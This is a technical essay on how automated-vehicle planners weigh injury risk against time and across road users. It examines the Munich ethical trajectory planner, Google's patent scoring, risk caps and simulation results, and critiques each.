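The choice of scale can reverse a planner's preferences. The table ranks four crashes from worst (1) to least bad (4), separately by the 2013 fractions, the Australian costs from Gildfind and Rees, and strict priority by highest AIS score. Each person has one injury. The first two columns sum the values for the three people in the last crash, which is itself contestable.

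| Crash | Fraction of a death | Harm | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AIS 5 chest injury | 0.593 (1) | A$54,700 (4) | 1 |
| One AIS 4 head injury | 0.266 (joint 3) | A$92,900 (2) | Joint 2 |
| One AIS 4 leg injury | 0.266 (joint 3) | A$64,000 (3) | Joint 2 |
| Three people, each with an AIS 3 leg injury | 0.315 (2) | A$129,900 (1) | 4 |

The chest injury is the worst outcome on two scales and the least bad on the third. The three leg injuries are the worst outcome under Harm and the least bad under strict priority. Even if a car predicted every injury perfectly, it would steer differently between these crashes depending on which scale its designers chose.

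The low cost of the chest injury may be misleading. In the Baltimore data, 22% of people with a single region scoring 5 died, as did 6% of those with one region scoring 4 and at most a minor injury elsewhere. If the Australian costs for AIS 4 and 5 cover only survivors, a designer should also count the chance of death, at A$332,300 per death. That would raise the cost of the chest injury to about A$116,000 and move it from fourth place to second. Doctors today would save more of these patients, but anyone reusing a cost figure needs to know whether it includes people who died.

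### The numbers in Google's patent

*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014) gives the full scale of points behind the Google example Goodall quotes, in which a car stuck behind a truck considers changing lanes to see the traffic light. The last column below divides the points for the pedestrian by the points for each event.

| Event | Points | Chance | Penalty | Number equal to one pedestrian |
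|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 | 1 |
| Being hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 5 |
| Being hit from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 | 10 |
| Being hit by the large truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 20 |
| Disrupting a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 | 2,000 |
| Losing the camera's current view | 10 | 10% | 1 | 10,000 |

The truck scores less than an oncoming vehicle, presumably because it is standing still and could only nudge the car. A second sensor adds another 0.5 points, which brings the penalties to 8 if the car has no turn planned. A better view of the light is worth 30 points, so the manoeuvre scores 22, and the car changes lanes because that exceeds a threshold of 10. If the car plans to turn right, the penalties rise to 58 and it stays in its lane. It stays because of the inconvenience, since the possible collisions contribute only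 6.5 of those points.

With these numbers, a car with no turn planned would still change lanes if its chance of hitting a pedestrian were as high as about 1 in 7,700. If a disrupted turn delays a lone passenger by two minutes, the lost time is worth 44 cents at the rate Goodall quotes. The points treat hitting a pedestrian as equivalent to 2,000 such turns, which puts its price at about $890.

Possibly no engineer intended that price, since the points are only illustrative, and the patent is not evidence that any car has used them. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, received another patent in 2022 under the same title, with Teller and Lombrozo again as the inventors, but that doesn't show what its cars do either. The example does show how easily round numbers that look cautious can produce an absurd trade. A factor of 2,000 between a pedestrian and a missed turn is far too small,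 because a missed turn matters so little.

Another flaw is that the points depend on the type of collision and not its speed, so hitting a pedestrian at walking pace scores the same as hitting one at 50 km/h. Changing the point values would not fix this, but combining an injury risk curve with severity weights would. The patent also suggests that a crash with a police car or ambulance might score higher than one with another vehicle, and that a passenger's annoyance could count as a bad event. It may be reasonable for a car to avoid both, but adding them to the same total makes it harder to tell how much of the score represents injury.

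### Whether to price injury at all

Many people object to any scale on which enough saved minutes can outweigh a death. Trottenberg and Rivkin answer that the value of a statistical life is a price for reducing risk, not for life itself. That answer works fairly well when a government chooses between crash barriers, because the people who pay for the barriers are broadly the people who drive past them.

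The wage studies apply less well to a car, because they are based on workers who took a risk themselves in return for higher pay. A car that overtakes a cyclist saves its passenger time by putting the cyclist at risk, and the cyclist hasn't agreed to this. Goodall finds the same problem in a patent for an automated car. When the car travels between a truck and a small car, it keeps closer to the small car, because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, this shifts crashes from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars without anyone's consent.

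The usual reply is that every trade-off implies a price, whether or not anybody writes it down. Suppose a planner with no dollar figures in it overtakes a cyclist to save a lone passenger 20 seconds whenever the added chance of killing the cyclist is below 1 in 10 million. The time is worth about 7.4 cents, so that threshold implies a value of $740,000 per life, about a twentieth of the official value. Trottenberg and Rivkin recommend a similar calculation for regulations, in which analysts divide a rule's cost by the deaths it prevents, counting injuries as fractions of a death, and ask whether the resulting "break-even" value is plausible.

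A car must accept some trades, because one that accepted no added risk could never drive. Even its sensors involve a trade. In *Misdetection Risk-aware Adaptive LiDAR Sensing for Automotive Driving*, Hogendoorn, Wosten and colleagues argue for concentrating a car's laser scanner on places such as crosswalks, because missing a pedestrian has far greater financial consequences than missing a distant vehicle.

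The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the price should come from wages or that one price should cover every case. A designer could reasonably demand a larger benefit before putting a cyclist at risk than before putting a passenger at the same risk, since the passenger chose the ride. The reply does show that a car's behavior implies a price even if the designer never states one. An unstated price is also harder for a cyclist or a regulator to challenge.

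Designers can make the choice easier to inspect by keeping the weights that compare injuries with one another separate from the weight that compares injuries with time. A regulator could then accept a planner's injury weights but reject the number of seconds it trades for an injury. Trottenberg and Rivkin similarly require government analysts to report the values of injuries and deaths separately as well as in total, because the two values come partly from different methods.

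## Putting expected injury into a vehicle's planner

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built at the Technical University of Munich compares paths partly by the expected injury from each. An injury curve is one part of that calculation, and errors in the other parts can matter as much.

### From a candidate path to a risk

The Munich planner starts from a route along the lanes. It generates candidate paths by varying the car's speed and sideways distance from that route two seconds ahead. Geisslinger (2024) reports in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* that planning further ahead brought no significant improvement and took longer to compute. The car replans every tenth of a second.

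A neural network predicts where the other road users will be at each tenth of a second, using a map and up to two seconds of their past movement. It gives each predicted position as a two-dimensional bell curve. The planner calculates what share of that curve lies where the road user would overlap with the vehicle. That share is the probability of a collision at that moment.

This figure covers only uncertainty about what other people will do. The planner does not account for sensor errors, such as measuring a cyclist's position wrongly or missing the cyclist altogether. The bell curves also spread past the edge of the road into places a vehicle cannot reach. Geisslinger acknowledges that this makes the planner underestimate the chance of a collision on the road.

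The planner measures harm as the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, which it calculates from delta-v using a logistic curve. The team fitted its curves to American crash reports. Crashes on the driver's side look worse in the data than the same crashes on the other side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The planner cannot detect which seats are occupied, so the team corrected the curves to treat both sides alike.

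Multiplying probability by harm gives the risk to each road user at each moment, but the planner needs one figure for the whole path. Geisslinger and colleagues use the highest risk at any moment, because adding the risks together could count the same collision more than once. If a cyclist swerves and stays in the car's way for half a second, five successive moments all include that one collision.

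That figure is right if every moment describes the same possible collision, but too low if they describe different ones. Suppose the car drives beside a cyclist for two seconds, with a collision probability of 0.1% at each of 20 moments and a harm of 0.2. The planner calculates a risk of 0.0002. If each moment represents a different possible swerve, the chance of a collision is 2% and the risk is 0.004, 20 times higher. The planner would give the same score to a quick pass with only one moment at that 0.1% probability.

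Geisslinger accepts that this is an approximation but sees no way to avoid it with this neural network, because the network predicts a spread of positions for each moment but not how the cyclist's position at one moment depends on the previous one.

### Fewer collisions or less injury

Including harm as well as collision probability can reverse a planner's choice. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist, with another car following closely. If it overtakes, it has a 1% chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.5. If it brakes, it has a 4% chance of being bumped by the car behind, with a harm of 0.05.

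| | Overtake | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of serious injury in a collision | 50% | 5% |
| Expected harm | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Collisions in 1,000 such encounters | 10 | 40 |
| Serious injuries in 1,000 such encounters | 5 | 2 |

Braking causes four times as many collisions as overtaking but fewer than half as many serious injuries. A planner that minimises expected harm would therefore brake, while one that minimises collisions would overtake.

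The choice depends on how accurate the harm estimates are. If the harm from hitting the cyclist were below 0.2 instead of 0.5, overtaking would be better on both counts. An injury curve that overstated the risk to cyclists by a factor of three would therefore make the car choose the worse option, as would an error of the same size in the collision probabilities.

### When no path is acceptable

Before comparing costs, the Munich planner sorts candidate paths into four groups: paths the car cannot physically drive, paths that run into something, paths whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable value, and valid paths. It then picks the lowest-cost path from the best non-empty group. If no path is valid, the planner considers only risk. The risk cost combines total risk with rules about equality, responsibility and the worst possible harm.

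In the example above, a maximum of 0.01 would allow both paths, and the car might overtake to save time. A maximum of 0.003 would allow only braking. At 0.001 neither path would pass, and if we ignore the fairness rules for simplicity, the planner would brake because braking has the lower expected harm.

This fallback makes the maximum a soft limit, which the car may exceed if every alternative does too.

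*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a different fallback. The car checks each action against a set of duties, and if no action is acceptable, it chooses based on harm and "valence". The method derives harm from delta-v and AIS scores, while valence is a rating of how strongly each road user's claim on the car should count. A designer who adopts this method has to defend the valence ratings as well as the injury estimates.

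### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in CommonRoad, a collection of simulated driving problems, some recorded from real traffic and others written by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner with no risk in its cost function.

The table gives the results from Geisslinger's dissertation, which took the weights for the fairness rules from a survey of 247 people. Each figure adds up the predicted probabilities of a MAIS3+ injury in the collisions that occurred, so it is roughly the number of serious injuries the model predicts.

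| People at risk | Munich planner | Selfish planner | Standard planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the automated car | 9.48 | 8.97 | 12.30 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users | 1.50 | 3.41 | 7.75 |
| Everyone else | 4.23 | 3.16 | 8.63 |
| Total | 15.21 | 15.54 | 28.68 |

Most of the benefit comes from considering risk at all, since both planners that did so cut total harm by almost half. The reduction is this large partly because the standard planner they were compared with had a cost function that covered only speed and lane position. A commercial planner would normally also try to keep its distance from other vehicles.

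The Munich planner's total is only 0.33 lower than the selfish planner's, or a third of one serious injury in 2,000 scenarios. A single extra crash could reverse that. The reduction for vulnerable road users is larger, at 1.91. Harm rises by 0.51 for the automated car's occupants and by 1.07 for everyone else, mostly people in other vehicles. This second group bears about twice as much of the increase as the car's occupants, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from vulnerable people to the automated car.

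Even the result for vulnerable road users is based on few collisions. In the team's earlier test, with equal weights for the fairness rules, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to people outside the car. In both tests, however, when the team compared the 100 highest calculated risks under each planner, those to vulnerable road users were lowest with the Munich planner.

The evaluation left out the responsibility rule because the simulated road users follow fixed paths and never react to the automated car. A simulated driver may run slowly into the back of the car, which a real driver would rarely do. The simulation also assumed that the car followed its planned path perfectly, and it scored injuries with the same model the planner used to minimise them. The evaluation can therefore show that the planner reduces predicted harm, but not that the predictions are right.

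The scenarios are also much harder than ordinary driving. In a 2023 competition on CommonRoad problems, the winning planners solved 36% of the problems in one phase and 50% in the other. The harm figures therefore cannot be used to predict how many people a fleet of such cars would injure.

The planner had not driven a real car. On a single laptop processor core, the prototype took about 2.7 milliseconds to evaluate each path, including risk and responsibility calculations. Evaluating a hundred paths would take 0.27 seconds, and prediction would add about 0.1 seconds, but the planner is meant to update every 0.1 seconds. Geisslinger expects faster code and parallel processing to close the gap. The code is public as TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, and rerunning all the scenarios takes about 48 hours with ten parallel threads and a graphics processor.

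### Averaging over uncertain positions and speeds

The Munich harm formula takes a single speed for each party, although the planner cannot predict exactly how fast another vehicle will be going. Using the average speed can understate harm, because a faster impact can add more risk than an equally slower one removes. Suppose a pedestrian's impact speed is equally likely to be 30 or 70 km/h. On Rosén and Sander's curve, the risk of death is 8% at the average speed of 50 km/h. The risks at 30 and 70 km/h are 1.5% and 35%, which average 18%.

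Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, avoid this error by averaging severity over everything the other vehicle might be doing. They define the risk at one moment as:

*R* = ∫ *s*(*θ*, *v*ₑ, *v*ₒ) *p*(*x*, *y*, *θ*, *v*ₒ) d*x* d*y* d*θ* d*v*ₒ

Here *x* and *y* give the other vehicle's position, *θ* its heading and *v*ₒ its speed. The function *p* measures how likely each combination is, and *s* gives the severity of the resulting collision. The automated car's speed, *v*ₑ, is known. The integral covers only combinations in which the two vehicles overlap.

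To calculate it quickly, the researchers cover each vehicle with overlapping circles, for example one each for the front, middle and rear. For every position of the other vehicle, they work out the headings at which each of its circles would touch each circle of the automated car. Each pair of circles has its own severity, so a front hitting a door can be rated as more severe than a front hitting a rear. If several pairs touch at once, the researchers average their severities. The circles extend slightly beyond the vehicles' real outlines, so the method overestimates the probability of a collision.

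In the team's example, severity is a form of kinetic energy multiplied by a weight. The weight is 20 when the front of one vehicle hits the middle of the other, 5 when the two fronts collide, and 1 for any other pair. The researchers chose these weights to demonstrate the method and did not fit them to injury records.

They then simulated a car that hits a stationary automated car from the side at 50 km/h. The highest risk was 121,000 when the moving car aimed at the driver's door, 107,000 at the front and 69,000 at the rear. These risks rank in the same order as the weights but differ much less, with the door less than twice as risky as the rear. One likely reason is that the simulation gave the other car's heading a standard deviation of 1.5 radians, or about 86 degrees. When a vehicle's heading is that uncertain, a planner can't predict which part of it will strike. Better data on how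 injuries differ by impact side would help that planner little until its sensors improved.

The energy formula also combines the two vehicles' speeds oddly, adding their squares in a head-on crash and subtracting one square from the other in a rear-end crash. The energy that can damage the vehicles and injure the people in them depends instead on the square of the closing speed. For cars travelling at 15 and 5 metres per second, a head-on crash is therefore four times as severe as a rear-end one, but the formula makes it only 1.25 times as severe, before weighting.

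A designer could replace the formula with an injury risk curve without changing the rest of the method, though the calculation might become slower. The present formula lets the researchers integrate exactly over heading and speed, so they need numerical integration only for the two position coordinates. With three circles per vehicle, one estimate takes 0.43 milliseconds on a laptop, and severity accounts for less than 0.01 of that. Adding severity to a planner that already calculates collision probabilities this way therefore takes little extra computation.

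Each estimate covers one moment and one other vehicle. Checking a two-second path at 20 moments would take about 9 milliseconds, and checking a hundred such paths would take nearly a second. So the method is better suited to planners that refine a single path than to planners that compare many, like the Munich one.

Related work has gone beyond simulation. In *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026) used crash data to identify the most common collisions between cars and pedestrians, then designed a risk-based system to avoid them and validated it in experiments.

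### Predicting injury or something easier

The Munich team kept its harm model simple because a car has no information about how many people are in another vehicle, where they are sitting or what safety equipment that vehicle has. The model also has to run for a very large number of possible collisions at every planning step.

In *Human injury-based safety decision of automated vehicles*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) applied data-mining tools to crash records to build a model that predicts human injury in real time. Their algorithm uses these predictions to choose actions that reduce the risk of injury. They also numerically analysed the ethical issues this raises.

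Many planners described as considering severity do not predict injury. *MC-Risk* (Link, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, calculates a map of danger around the car, which a planner can use as a cost. For other vehicles, it multiplies the probability of an accident by a "virtual mass" that depends on the vehicle's mass, type and speed, with three adjustable constants. For pedestrians, it uses a separate formula scaled by another adjustable number. Neither formula relates its values to specific injuries, such as a broken leg, or to death.

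In tests on simulated collisions, *MC-Risk* identified dangerous road users better than a rule that flags everyone within a fixed distance, scoring 68.6% on the main measure against the rule's 65.7%. This is evidence that the map finds hazards early, but it does not show that a planner using the map would injure fewer people.

Impact speed is a more direct measure, but the injury expected at a given speed depends on who is hit. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,880 simulations of an emergency at a T-junction. Evasive steering avoided 81% of collisions and lowered the average remaining impact speed to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone.

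On Monfort and Mueller's average curve, that change would cut a pedestrian's risk of serious injury or death from about 7% to 3%. For someone in a car of equal weight in a head-on crash, the risk would fall from about 0.2% to 0.1% on Wang's curve for NHTSA. Both calculations are rough because they use average speeds, but they show why a planner should not value the same reduction in speed equally for everyone.

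### How travel time sets the price of injury

If a planner treats risk purely as a cost, the weight it gives to time determines how much injury it will accept. In the simplest case, the cost of a path is:

*J* = *w*_R*R* + *w*_T*T*

Here *R* is the risk of serious injury and *T* the travel time in seconds. The car takes a riskier path if *w*_T multiplied by the time saved exceeds *w*_R multiplied by the added risk. The ratio *w*_R/*w*_T is therefore the number of seconds the planner treats as equal to one serious injury.

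A risk weight that looks cautious can still put a low value on injury. If a designer gives risk a weight of 100,000 and time a weight of 1, a serious injury counts the same as 100,000 seconds of delay, or about 28 hours. At the $13.30 an hour that Goodall quotes, that values a serious injury at about $370. The car would overtake a cyclist to save 20 seconds even if doing so added a risk of serious injury of up to 1 in 5,000.

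The official American figures from the same period give a very different ratio. They value a MAIS 3 injury at about $987,000, or 267 million seconds of travel. With this ratio, the car would overtake only if the added risk were below about 1 in 13 million. The true limit should be lower still, because MAIS3+ also includes worse injuries and some deaths.

The trade-off between risk and time can be harder to see when a planner weighs risk against something other than time. The Munich planner penalises the difference between the car's speed and its target speed, so it accepts more risk to overtake a slower vehicle. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, the car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming trucks. It overtook when risk was only a term in the cost function, but stayed behind when the planner had a maximum acceptable risk of 1 in 10 million.

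The maximum worked there without any rule about scooters or safe gaps, but it can work only if the planner's horizon is long enough to include the danger. With a horizon of one second instead of two, the planner could not properly assess the risk of overtaking and might enter a situation it could not foresee.

### Choosing a maximum acceptable risk

A cap on risk stops a planner from taking the largest risks, however much time they would save, but a stricter cap does not always make a car safer. Geisslinger ran the 2,000 scenarios with several caps, using both the standard and Munich planners.

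| Cap on risk | Average risk per 100,000, standard planner | Average risk per 100,000, Munich planner | Total harm, Munich planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 3.83 | 15.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.29 | 3.38 | 14.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.13 | 2.62 | 13.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.25 | 2.46 | 12.00 |
| 1 in a million | 8.63 | 2.48 | 12.73 |

*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) reports that lower caps can reduce risk. Here, adding a cap of 1 in 100,000 to the Munich planner lowered total harm by 21%, a much larger gain than the Munich planner's advantage over the selfish planner. The strictest cap did slightly worse than the 1 in 100,000 cap.

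Geisslinger attributes this to the simulated traffic, which never reacts, so a car that slows or stops to avoid risk may get hit. For the standard planner, another reason is probably that its costs don't include risk, so once every path exceeds the cap, it cannot distinguish a path slightly above the cap from one far above it. The stricter the cap, the more often this happens. The Munich planner avoids this problem because its fallback chooses by risk alone. A designer who wants a cap should therefore include a risk cost as well.

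Capping the probability of a collision can lead to a different manoeuvre than capping expected harm. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of an event, such as a collision, regardless of how bad it is. In the earlier example, a 2% cap on the probability of a collision would allow the car to overtake the cyclist but not to brake, although braking has less than half the expected harm. A cap of 0.003 on expected harm would allow braking but not overtaking.

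*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares four ways of reducing an uncertain outcome to one number and finds that no path is best under all of them. The table applies them to the cyclist example. *Value at risk* at 97% is the level of harm that the outcome has a 97% chance of not exceeding. *Conditional value at risk* is the average harm in the worst 3% of cases.

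| Measure | Overtake | Brake | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.005 | 0.002 | Brake |
| Worst case | 0.5 | 0.05 | Brake |
| Value at risk, 97% | 0 | 0.05 | Overtake |
| Conditional value at risk, 97% | 0.17 | 0.05 | Brake |

Value at risk favours overtaking because the collision with the cyclist has a probability of only 1%, and the measure leaves out anything rarer than 3%. Raising the level to 99.5% would reverse the result. Injuries are nearly always rare and sometimes terrible, so value at risk is a poor choice for them unless the designer sets the level extremely high.

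Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of a maximum acceptable risk to public debate. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* makes a first attempt to set a figure by comparing automated cars with other means of transport, much as regulators weigh a new drug's risks against its benefits.

Any such figure has to account for how often the car chooses a path. If each path lasts two seconds, a car that always ran a risk of 1 in 100,000 per path would seriously injure someone about every 56 hours. At 1 in 10 million, the cap in the scooter example, it would do so about every 5,600 hours. A designer who wants to control how many people a car injures over its lifetime therefore needs a limit on risk per hour or per kilometre, as well as a cap on each path.

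## Adding up risk across people

When a car passes a cyclist, its path creates separate risks for the cyclist, the car's passengers and any oncoming driver. A planner that gives each path a single cost needs an *aggregation* rule to combine these risks. Injury data can't supply that rule, because crash records may show that a manoeuvre endangers the cyclist more than the passengers, but not how much of the passengers' safety the car should give up to protect the cyclist.

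The Munich planner uses four rules. In the formulas, *N* is the number of road users, *R*ᵢ is the risk to person *i* on a given path, and *H*ᵢ is the harm that person would suffer in a collision.

Average risk: *J*_B = Σ*R*ᵢ / *N*

Equality: *J*_E = Σ|*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (number of pairs of people)

Worst harm: *J*_M = (largest *H*ᵢ)^γ

Responsibility: *J*_R = Σ*r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ

The planner multiplies the first three by the weights *w*_B, *w*_E and *w*_M and adds the results. It then subtracts a discount based on *J*_R to give less weight to people responsible for the danger. Geisslinger took the weights from a survey: 0.535 for average risk, 0.117 for equality and 0.347 for worst harm.

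### Average risk

If a cyclist faces a 1% risk of serious injury and nobody else is in view, the average risk per person is 1%. Adding nine people who are standing on the far pavement, at no risk, lowers the average to 0.1%, although the cyclist is in just as much danger.

Averaging makes no difference when the planner compares only average risks, because *N* is the same for every path. It matters when the planner weighs average risk against something that isn't divided by *N*, such as delay. With the nine bystanders in view, averaging would raise the risk of serious injury that a car accepts to save 20 seconds from about 1 in 13 million to 1 in 1.3 million.

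Averaging also doesn't account for how many people are endangered. If ten people each face a 1% risk of serious injury, the average is 0.01, the same as for the cyclist alone, but the expected number of serious injuries is ten times as high.

Geisslinger divides by *N* so that this cost stays in the same range however many people are present. If the planner added the risks up instead, the many small risks in a busy square might keep the car from moving much. But if those risks are real, the car ought to drive more cautiously there than on an empty road. The planner's cap on risk offers some protection because it combines risks only for the car's occupants, so bystanders do not dilute the cyclist's risk.

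### Equality

The equality rule is meant to stop the planner from putting all the risk on one person. In one of Geisslinger's examples, the first option gives one person a 50% chance of a harm of 1 and leaves the other safe. The second gives both people a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. The planner would choose the first option under the average rule, because the total risk is 0.5 instead of 0.6, but the second under the equality rule.

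The rule can also make one person worse off without helping anyone. Suppose a passenger faces a 2% risk on either of two paths, while a pedestrian faces 2% on one path and none on the other. If average risk and equality have equal weights and the worst harm is the same on both paths, the penalty is 0.02 for endangering both people and 0.03 for endangering only the passenger (0.01 for average risk plus 0.02 for inequality), so the planner would take the path that endangers both.

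Philosophers call this *levelling down*. With these formulas, it can happen whenever *w*_E is more than half of *w*_B, however many people are involved. It can't happen with the survey weights, because 0.117 is less than half of 0.535, but it can with the equal weights that Geisslinger and colleagues used in their earlier simulations.

A designer could avoid this problem and still protect the person at greatest risk by squaring each risk before adding them up. The path that endangers only the passenger would then total 0.0004 and the other 0.0008, so the planner would not endanger the pedestrian. In Geisslinger's example, squaring gives 0.25 for the first option and 0.18 for the second, so it still favours sharing the risk. The designer would have to justify squaring over some other power, but under any such rule, making a person safer lowers the total.

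### Worst harm

The worst-harm rule ranks options only by the harm to the person who would be hurt most, regardless of how likely the collision is. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two options. The first gives one person a 1% chance of a harm of 1 and leaves everyone else unharmed. The second gives everyone a certain harm of 0.99. The rule selects the second option, however large the group is, because 0.99 is less than 1.

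The same paper describes this rule, known as *maximin*, as a strategy for when the probabilities are unknown, but the Munich planner calculates them. The planner's bell curves also never reach zero, so the worst harm may come from a collision that is practically impossible.

The exponent γ, which is at least 1, brings this cost into a range similar to that of the other costs. A larger γ also gives severe harms more weight relative to mild ones. If γ were 10, a harm of 0.5 would have a cost of about 0.001 and a harm of 0.9 a cost of about 0.35, so the cost would rise sharply for the most dangerous collisions and barely differ among the rest.

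### Responsibility

The share *r*ᵢ runs from 0, for someone with no responsibility for the danger, to just under 1. The planner calculates the area that each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules. If it predicts a collision with a pedestrian outside that area, such as someone crossing on a red light, it treats the pedestrian as responsible. Drivers of heavy vehicles get a small share however they behave, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. Geisslinger leaves the exact values to later research.

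The 2022 preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues subtracts *w*_B*J*_R without dividing it by *N*. Together, the average and the discount therefore give the risk to person *i* a weight of *w*_B(1/*N* − *r*ᵢ), which is negative when *r*ᵢ exceeds 1/*N*. In a scene with ten people, the weight is negative for a pedestrian with a share of 0.2. Raising this pedestrian's risk from zero to 1% would add 0.001*w*_B to the average term and 0.002*w*_B to the discount, so the path would look better.

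The preprint states that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit, but its formula does not guarantee this. Geisslinger's dissertation addresses this problem by dividing the discount by *N*, so the weight becomes *w*_B(1 − *r*ᵢ)/*N*, which is always positive. The simulations left out the responsibility rule, so they tested neither version. Anyone reusing the planner should check which formula their copy of the code contains.

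Even the corrected discount can make the planner prefer a more dangerous path when it is combined with the equality rule. Suppose a pedestrian with a share of 0.7 faces a risk of 0.001 on one path and 0.005 on another, and an oncoming driver faces 0.01 on both. With the survey weights and the same worst harm, the first path scores 0.0038 and the second 0.0037, and the planner picks the lower score. It would make the pedestrian five times as likely to be seriously injured, with no benefit to the driver, because the second path narrows the gap between their risks. With these weights, this can happen to the person at lowest risk once their share exceeds about 0.56.

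A car may also not see enough to judge responsibility correctly. The preprint notes that a pedestrian may run into the road out of carelessness or to escape an attacker. Geisslinger adds that a driver who seems at fault may be reacting to a vehicle outside the car's sensor range. A large discount would therefore sometimes penalise people who have done nothing wrong.

### The rules in simulation

Geisslinger also ran the 2,000 scenarios with each of the first three rules on its own. As before, each figure is roughly the number of serious injuries the model predicts.

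| People at risk | Average risk only | Equality only | Worst harm only | All three, survey weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the automated car | 9.32 | 14.74 | 16.26 | 9.48 |
| Vulnerable road users | 1.58 | 0.89 | 5.10 | 1.50 |
| Everyone else | 4.00 | 4.61 | 6.55 | 4.23 |
| Total | 14.90 | 20.24 | 27.91 | 15.21 |

Vulnerable road users, whom the worst-harm rule is supposed to protect, suffered more than three times as much harm under it as under the average rule. Total harm under the worst-harm rule was close to the 28.68 of the standard planner, which ignores risk. The equality rule protected vulnerable road users best, but for each unit of harm it spared them, the car's occupants suffered nearly eight more units.

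Adding equality and worst harm to the average rule lowered harm to vulnerable road users by 0.08 and raised total harm by 0.31, but both changes are far too small to distinguish from chance. The three rules often lead to similar paths, though in some scenarios the paths they choose are on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. A regulator who wanted to know how a planner's weights affect its paths in practice could start with those scenarios.

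### Where the weights come from

Each of the survey's nine questions offered two options, and each option gave two people a stated chance of a collision and a stated harm. After excluding anyone who answered a question in under two seconds, Geisslinger found the weights that best fitted each remaining participant's answers and averaged them. For 80.6% of the 247 participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers. Random answers would fit about 7% of the time, so the three rules seem to capture much of how people made these choices.

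The averages are weaker evidence of what the public wants. About 80% of the participants were men, and most were German. Participants also disagreed widely, with individual weights for worst harm spread over about 85 percentage points. The survey presented harm as the severity of an injury, with 1 as the worst possible, but the planner uses the same number as the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, so a harm of 0.6 means a 60% chance of one.

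The designers could instead let each owner choose the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues' 2021 paper discusses an "ethical knob" that runs from altruist to egoist, with higher insurance premiums for selfish settings. But a cyclist would still have no say in how the car behind is set. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scores paths by how well they fit different people's reasons, such as complying with regulations, and gives those people's priorities adjustable weights. This includes more points of view, but somebody still has to set the weights.

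Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticise the Munich planner more fundamentally. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other.

Geisslinger traces the worst-harm rule to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed giving priority to the worst-off when designing a society's basic institutions. Rawls's argument was about those institutions, so it does not show that a car should ignore probabilities when it changes lanes.

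The objection about conflict is less damaging, since Geisslinger chose several rules precisely because each one fails alone. In the dissertation, Geisslinger defends this as an engineer's approach, meant to improve on existing planners rather than to be a perfect theory. That is reasonable if the combination improves on simpler rules, but in the simulations it did no better overall than the average rule.

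Kirchmair and Paulo later wrote a book on the subject, in which they argue that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save. Hölzer (2025) reviews the book in *Enter Technico*.

### Risk from other people's point of view

The Munich planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that two people in the same encounter can face different risks, because a crash may hurt one more than the other and one may not see the other coming. For example, a driver being overtaken through a blind spot doesn't know what the overtaking car is about to do. They write that the Munich planner accounts for neither difference. They are right that it ignores differences in what each person can see, but its harm formula does allow for unequal injuries by giving the lighter party the larger delta-v.

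Their study compared three planners. The egoistic one minimised risk from the car's point of view, the altruistic one minimised risk from other road users' points of view, and the collective one minimised the average of the two. All three also tried to follow a set route and speed. The researchers ran them in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recorded traffic on an American highway. Models of how well other people can predict a car's movements are still at an early stage, so the researchers set the uncertainty in those predictions by hand at three levels.

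Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk itself and reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited for it to pass. The collective car also drove more assertively when other people could predict its movements well. In one merging scenario, it took a narrow gap when their uncertainty was low and waited for a larger gap when their uncertainty was higher.

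The altruistic planner gave the worst overall results. It put its own car at much greater risk but didn't consistently make others much safer than the collective planner did. The collective planner matched or beat the egoistic one on overall risk, and its advantage was largest when other people could predict the car well.

These percentages are changes in calculated risk, not in injuries. The researchers used the energy formula from their earlier work, and the simulated road users never reacted to the car. A driver who is unsure about the car can crash by braking or swerving at the wrong moment, but the simulation can't show how often that happens. Avoiding alarming a driver may be considerate in any case, but a planner that counts alarm as risk of injury will overstate how many injuries it prevents.

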